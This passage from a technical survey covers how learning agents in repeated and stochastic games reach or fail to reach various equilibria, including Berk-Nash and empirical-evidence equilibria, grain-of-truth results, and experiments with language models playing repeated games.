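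The experiments used neural networks and a related learning algorithm. Players who remembered the last two rounds earned more than players who used only their current observation, both in a version of the two-player tiger problem and in a game where two nodes share a communication channel. In the channel game, the players without memory failed to learn at all. In a third game, players with memory learned to coordinate their movements to collect food on a 4 × 4 grid. The players shared a reward in all three games, so they didn't test how well the method works when players' interests differ.

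## Consistency with observed frequencies, and whether learners reach it

Equilibrium consistency requires players to know each other's strategies and derive exact Bayesian beliefs from them. Sequential equilibrium also requires beliefs about events that never happen. A player with a small model can't do this, but it can compare the model's predictions with what it sees over a long time. Empirical consistency requires only that the two agree.

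### Models that match what their users see

Nicolas Dudebout and Jeff Shamma defined an equilibrium based on this requirement in *Empirical evidence equilibria in stochastic games* (2012). An exact best response in a stochastic game can be too complex to compute or carry out, and players may not understand how their environment works. In this equilibrium, each player therefore models only the signals it receives and ignores how its own actions affect the others through the environment.

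In the version that Hamed and colleagues use, the game has these parts:

- a hidden environment, whose state changes with everyone's actions and which sends each player a signal in every round;
- a finite memory for each player, which moves from one state to the next according to the signal;
- a model for each player, which gives the probability of every possible signal in each memory state;
- a policy for each player, which chooses an action in each memory state.

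The model and the policy may also depend on a local state that the player can see, such as its stock of goods. The players are in equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, each player's policy is optimal assuming that player's model is true. Second, when all the players follow their policies, the long-run frequency of each signal in each memory state equals its probability in that player's model.

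The memory is a deterministic finite machine, like an information state machine, but its labels are predictions about signals. These predictions need not be close to those of an exact Bayesian belief.

Suppose Ann plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, and her memory has a single state. Her model is then one number, the probability that the other player cooperates. Whatever that number is, defecting earns her more in the current round and, according to her model, changes nothing later. She therefore defects, tit-for-tat defects in return, and the observed frequency of cooperation falls to zero. Her model now correctly predicts permanent defection. She earns 1 per round and never learns that steady cooperation would earn her 3.

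A slightly larger model would correct this. If Ann also keeps track of her own last move and occasionally makes a different move by mistake, she sees that the other player copies her previous move. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, her best plan is then to cooperate.

Dudebout and Shamma (2014), in *Exogenous empirical-evidence equilibria in perfect-monitoring repeated games yield correlated equilibria*, consider models like Ann's first one, which treat the other players' behaviour as an outside influence. They prove that if players with such models see all actions, their play in an empirical-evidence equilibrium forms a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions in which no player, told its own action, would gain by switching to another. The only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma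 is mutual defection, so players who all use such models can't sustain cooperation.

### When repeated adjustment settles down

Hamed and colleagues study whether players can reach an empirical evidence equilibrium by adjusting their models and policies. The players repeat three steps:

1. Each player chooses the best action in each memory state, given its current estimates of the actions' long-run values.
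2. All the players follow these policies for long enough to observe the signal frequencies, and each sets its model to the frequencies it saw.
3. Each player updates its value estimates once, using the new model.

If actions don't affect the environment, the frequencies never change. Each player then faces an ordinary planning problem with a fixed model, and the values converge. If actions do affect the environment, every change of policy can change the frequencies, which may require another change of policy.

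Hamed and colleagues prove that the process still converges if actions affect the environment weakly enough. Their proof first limits how much a change in the players' policies can change the signal frequencies. It then limits the effect on the value estimates. If two models differ by at most e in the probability of any signal, the long-run values differ by at most

e × n × G / (1 − δ)²,

where n is the number of possible signals, G is the largest reward in size and δ is the discount factor. If this difference is too small to change which action looks best, the policies stop changing and the models settle.

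The theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists and that each player has a strictly best action in every situation at that equilibrium. A second theorem avoids this assumption by letting players choose better actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the best one. If the coupling is weak enough, the players converge to an approximate version of the equilibrium.

In a numerical example, two agents share an environment with four hidden states. Each agent sees one of two signals and remembers only the last one. A weight α sets how much the agents' actions affect the dynamics, from 0 for no influence to 1 for the full action-dependent dynamics. When α = 0.9 the policies settle, but when α = 1 the second agent's policy cycles.

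The example's payoffs explain the difference. The second agent's first action yields 31 if the next signal is 1 and −100 if it is 2. Its second action yields −21 and −37, respectively. The first action is therefore better only if the probability of signal 1 is above 63/115, or about 0.548. At α = 0.9, if the agent always takes its first action, signal 1 follows signal 2 about 55% of the time, which is just enough. At α = 1, the same policy lowers this to 53%, so the agent switches to its second action after signal 2. That raises the frequency to 58%, so the agent switches back.

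The proof's bounds are too loose to cover this example even at α = 0.9. Under these bounds, a model error of 0.001 could change the second agent's values by 2.2, but the values of that agent's two actions after signal 2 differ by less than 1. Hamed and colleagues report that the process often converges well outside the range where they can prove convergence.

### What each kind of equilibrium lets players get wrong

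Several other equilibrium concepts also allow false beliefs. Li and colleagues distinguish concepts that require correct probabilities for everything that can actually happen from those that require only the best available fit.

| Equilibrium | What a player must get right | What it may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | the probabilities of what it observes, given its own actions | what would follow actions it never takes |
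| Subjective | the probabilities of the future course of play | what others would do after histories that never occur |
| Berk-Nash | nothing exactly, but its belief must fit the observations at least as well as any other it considers | any part of the game, if its set of possible models leaves out the truth |
| Empirical evidence | the long-run frequency of each signal in each memory state | the hidden state, the other players and the effects of its own actions |

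Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma always cooperate, and each wrongly believes that the other plays grim trigger. With a discount factor of 0.9, each thinks defecting would not increase their payoff, so they keep cooperating and never see anything that contradicts their beliefs. This is both a self-confirming equilibrium and a subjective equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could earn more by always defecting.

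Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, go further and allow for the possibility that all of a player's models are false. The player must then assign probability only to the models whose predicted outcomes are closest to the actual ones in Kullback–Leibler distance. The player's own behaviour affects those outcomes, so it also affects which false model fits best. If the truth is among the player's models, the concept reduces to self-confirming equilibrium, and if only one distribution also fits the observations, it reduces to Nash equilibrium.

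One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples shows how acting on a false model can generate data that seem to support it. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor believes that the second performance equals the first, plus an effect of the feedback, plus noise. The instructor's payoff increases with the quality of the second performance, but is reduced for criticising an above-average performance or praising a below-average one.

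Let this cost be twice the size of the performance. An instructor who begins by giving honest feedback sees students improve by 0.80 on average after criticism and get worse by 0.80 after praise. These changes are regression to the mean, but in the instructor's model the feedback causes them. The instructor therefore starts to praise only performances above 0.80, which makes the average decline after praise larger. The process settles at a threshold of 0.88, where praise seems to lower the next performance by 1.43 and criticism seems to raise it by 0.33. The unjustified criticism has an average cost to the instructor of about 0.26 per student and does not improve performance.

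More data of the same kind will not correct the instructor, because the average changes match the model's predictions exactly. A more detailed test would reveal the error. For example, after a performance of −2 and criticism, the model predicts −1.67, but the actual average is 0.

Esponda and Pouzo also prove that if Bayesian learners with such models settle on a stable way of playing, it must be a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They do not prove that the learners always settle.

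Private information can produce a similar error even if the true strategy is on the player's list. Li and colleagues designed a learner that evaluates each candidate strategy using its own belief about the hidden state, although the opponent acts on a different belief. A wrong strategy may then fit the observations better than the true one. They prove that the learner's belief settles on the best-fitting candidates and that overall play converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In a test based on measurements from 64 virtual servers and ten types of intrusion, the learner adapted to changing attacks faster than existing reinforcement learning methods.

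### Learning the other player's strategy

Players can keep incorrect models in these equilibria. Whether players who model each other can learn correct models is a separate question. It is harder to answer than for one learner facing an adaptive opponent, because each player's learning changes what the other has to learn.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game can learn to predict each other's play accurately. In their model, everyone sees all actions, and each player starts with a belief about the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to it. The theorem requires a "grain of truth": no player may assign probability zero to an event that has positive probability under the strategies actually in play. It is enough for every player to assign some positive probability to the others' true strategies. Under this condition, the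 players' predictions become accurate and their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) reviews the theorem and later work on it.

Even a tiny grain of truth is enough for prediction. Suppose Ann gives Bob's true strategy a probability of 1/1,000. The ratio of her probability for any sequence of his actions to the true probability is then at least 1/1,000. Each bad prediction tends to lower this ratio, so she can't keep making them. On average, her probabilities for his next action are wrong by 0.1 or more in at most 345 rounds, however long the game lasts.

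The theorem allows Bob's behaviour to change over time. His initial belief, his way of updating it and his way of choosing actions together determine what he will do after every history. That rule is a single strategy, even if he changes his mind in every round, and Ann's belief has to include that strategy.

Her predictions only need to become accurate along the actual course of play. The two players who wrongly suspect each other of playing grim trigger satisfy the theorem, because two actual grim-trigger players would also cooperate forever and would be in a Nash equilibrium.

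### Why the true strategy may be missing

The grain of truth is hard to guarantee. In the guessing game, suppose Ann always guesses the action she thinks more likely, and Bob, who gains when she is wrong, has learned her strategy. His best response is to play the other action in every round. She gave that action a probability of at most one half each time, so she gave his first 20 actions together a probability of at most one in a million. If she had given his strategy an initial probability of 1/1,000, she would have given those actions a probability of at least 1/1,000. Over enough rounds, the same argument rules out any positive initial probability. His best response therefore can't be among the strategies she considers possible, however many there are.

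John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that the problem is general. Roughly, if the players consider a rich enough set of strategies, they cannot all learn to predict one another and also play best responses after every possible history. The optimal strategies tend to fall outside the set the players can learn.

With finite-state models, the conflict arises because a learner does not know which machine it faces. The best response to a *known* machine needs no more states than that machine has. But if Ann believes that Bob chose either the A-policy or the B-policy at the start and never switches, no finite machine can reproduce her best guesses exactly, as explained earlier. If Bob considers only finite-state machines, he leaves out her strategy. If he also considers strategies that keep a running count, his own best response may become more complex, and it may then be missing from the strategies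 Ann considers.

A finite machine, such as the eleven-state counter described earlier, may still be a good approximation. But if Bob treats its predictions as certain, Bayes' rule eliminates it after the first wrong one. To keep the machine, he has to allow for occasional errors, which makes his predictions permanently less precise.

Learning can also fail because rational players rarely randomise. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that rational players almost never learn to predict each other in games like the guessing game when each player's payoffs change by small random amounts that only that player knows. The only equilibrium of the original game requires both players to choose unpredictably. But a player is willing to randomise only if its actions are worth exactly the same to it, which almost never happens with random payoffs, so each player picks a definite action in nearly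 every round. If both could predict these actions reliably, each would play a best response to the other's action, which is impossible because one of them always loses and would do better by changing.

Thomas Norman found a way round part of Nachbar's result in 2022. Players don't need to predict or respond well after histories that never occur, so it is enough if they do so along the actual course of play. According to Kang's review, this resolves the conflict except in one class of games, which Norman calls MM\*. To recognise them, compare two payoffs for each player:

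- the most the player can secure by committing to a single action, when the others choose the best response to it that is worst for the player;
- the lowest payoff to which the others can hold the player if it responds as well as it can.

A game is MM\* if the first payoff is lower than the second for every player. In the guessing game, the first payoff is −1, because the opponent responds to a commitment to A or B with the other action. The second is 0, because neither side can hold the other below 0. The game is therefore MM\*, and the difficulty remains. In the prisoner's dilemma, both payoffs are 1, so the game is not MM\* and Norman's solution applies.

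The same condition on initial beliefs matters when the world has a hidden state. In *On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) extended the positive result to players who plan with interactive POMDPs. Players whose initial beliefs are compatible with the truth reach an approximate subjective equilibrium in finite time and an exact one in the limit. But Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz found it difficult to construct natural initial beliefs that met the condition, and concluded that this counts against using equilibria as the solution for such problems.

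### Testing beliefs and replacing them

Players can avoid the need for a grain of truth by giving up full Bayesian learning. In Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, each player holds one belief at a time about how the others play a one-shot game. The players repeat the game in long blocks, called epochs:

1. Each player keeps its policy fixed for the whole epoch. The policy is a smooth best response to its belief, so it gives better actions a higher probability but never rules any out.
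2. At the end of the epoch, each player decides at random whether to test its belief against the actions it observed.
3. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random from a finite grid.
4. If the belief passes, the player usually keeps it, but still replaces it with a small probability that falls as the player's expected payoff rises.

Yang and Wu call a state consistent if every player's belief is within a fixed distance of the others' actual policies. With suitable settings, every consistent state is an approximate Nash equilibrium. As the rate of random replacement and the errors of the test approach zero, the players spend almost all their time in such states.

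The fourth step determines which equilibrium they end up in. If a player's expected payoff is u, the probability of replacing a belief that passed can be ξᵘ, where ξ is a small number. Suppose ξ is 0.01 and a game has two equilibria, one with payoffs of 3 and 1 and the other with payoffs of 2 and 2. In the first, the player who gets 1 replaces its belief after 1% of its successful tests, while in the second each player does so after 0.01% of them. The second equilibrium therefore lasts much longer, although the total payoff is the same. In general, the process favours the equilibrium that gives the worst-off player the most. If the players use different functions of their payoffs in place of u, it can favour a player who is harder to satisfy.

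*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the result to games with visible states, in which players may see only noisy signals of one another's actions. A belief now gives the other players' action probabilities in every state, and is consistent only if accurate in all of them. If the state is the record of the last L public signals, players are using finite-state strategies. Wang and Wu prove that a longer memory never lowers the payoff the process selects for the worst-off player, adjusted for the function that determines its exploration.

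The players' success may harm others. Wang and Wu apply the theorem to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium each produces 4 and earns 16, but if each produced 3, both would earn 18 and customers would pay 6 instead of 4. Firms can learn to collude like this without being programmed to maximise their joint profit. If they are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough, suitable settings make every long-run outcome collusive, with each firm earning more than in the one-shot equilibrium. Identical firms can come as close as they like to the monopoly profit.

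These results concern the very long run, and the search for consistent beliefs may be slow. In a prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, a belief specifies the probability of cooperation in each of four states. If the probabilities vary in steps of 0.1, there are 14,641 possible beliefs. With two rounds of memory, there are 16 states and about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ possible beliefs. Each player has to find a belief that fits the other's current policy, and players who draw new beliefs uniformly at random could hardly find one in a realistic time.

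### Language models that infer each other's strategies

Kang asks whether language models can reach an equilibrium without special training. Standard theorems assume players choose exact best responses, but language models produce answers by random sampling. Kang therefore studies a rule in which a player draws one strategy at random from its current belief about the opponent and then plays a best response to that strategy.

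If the player's belief gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to a finite list of strategies, this rule loses at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

compared with a best response to the whole belief, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This is the probability that two independent draws would give different strategies. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is at most 0.18. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is at most 0.02. The loss disappears as the player becomes certain of the opponent's strategy.

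Kang proves that players who use this rule eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, if the game is not MM\* and three conditions hold. Each player's list must contain the other player's true strategy. Every strategy on the list must always give every action at least some fixed positive probability. And actual play must keep producing evidence against the wrong strategies.

The first two conditions are hard to combine when both players use the rule, because each player's true strategy is then the rule itself. As a player becomes nearly certain of its opponent's strategy, the probability that the rule selects anything worse than a best response approaches zero. That violates the second condition unless the player is indifferent between all its actions. Adding deliberate mistakes would restore the condition, but then the players would reach only an approximate equilibrium.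 Kang's more general theorem avoids this problem because it requires only that beliefs contain a grain of truth and that players eventually respond almost optimally to them.

In the experiments, two copies of the language model Qwen 3.5-27B played each other for 200 rounds. Kang compared three versions. One chose actions directly, one predicted the opponent's next action and then responded to it, and one used the sampling rule and simulated future rounds to evaluate its options. The five games were:

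- a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes;
- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a game between two sellers who can take turns running promotions;
- a game between a helper and a recipient who may work or shirk;
- a game between a seller who chooses the quality of a product and a buyer who decides whether to buy.

The first test measured how often play in rounds 161 to 180 matched either a one-shot equilibrium or a particular cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. The second measured only how often play matched the cooperative equilibrium, after both agents had been prompted to expect it strongly. Each figure is an average over 20 matches.

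| Game | Any equilibrium: direct choice | Any equilibrium: one-step prediction | Any equilibrium: sampling rule | Cooperative equilibrium: one-step prediction | Cooperative equilibrium: sampling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 92.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60% | 100% | 87.8% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Promotions | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 94.8% |
| Helper and recipient | 64.5% | 100% | 97.2% | 0% | 93.3% |
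| Seller and buyer | 0% | 100% | 89.8% | 0% | 93.5% |

Direct choice never followed the cooperative equilibrium. In the first test, it scored 60% to 64.5%, which is not much better than chance because two of the four possible outcomes count as a success in every game except promotions.

The second test supports Kang's claim that agents must consider the long-term effects of their actions to follow a cooperative equilibrium. However, both agents used the same model and received the same prompt, which told them which strategy to expect, so they had the grain of truth from the start. The test shows that they could keep to a strategy they expected of each other, but not that they could discover it.

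The prisoner's dilemma result for one-step prediction is also puzzling, because the agents cooperated every time in the second test. Defecting gives a higher payoff in the current round whatever the opponent does, so an agent that chose the best response to a predicted action would always defect. The agents therefore can't have been following the rule that the theory assumes.

Kang then removed the payoff table, so each agent had to learn its own payoffs from noisy observations. The noise was large enough to reverse the order of the two closest payoffs in about a quarter of single comparisons. Agents that used the sampling rule followed the cooperative equilibrium 98% of the time in the coordination game and 71% to 81% of the time in the other games. Agents that used one-step prediction never followed it, even in the prisoner's dilemma.
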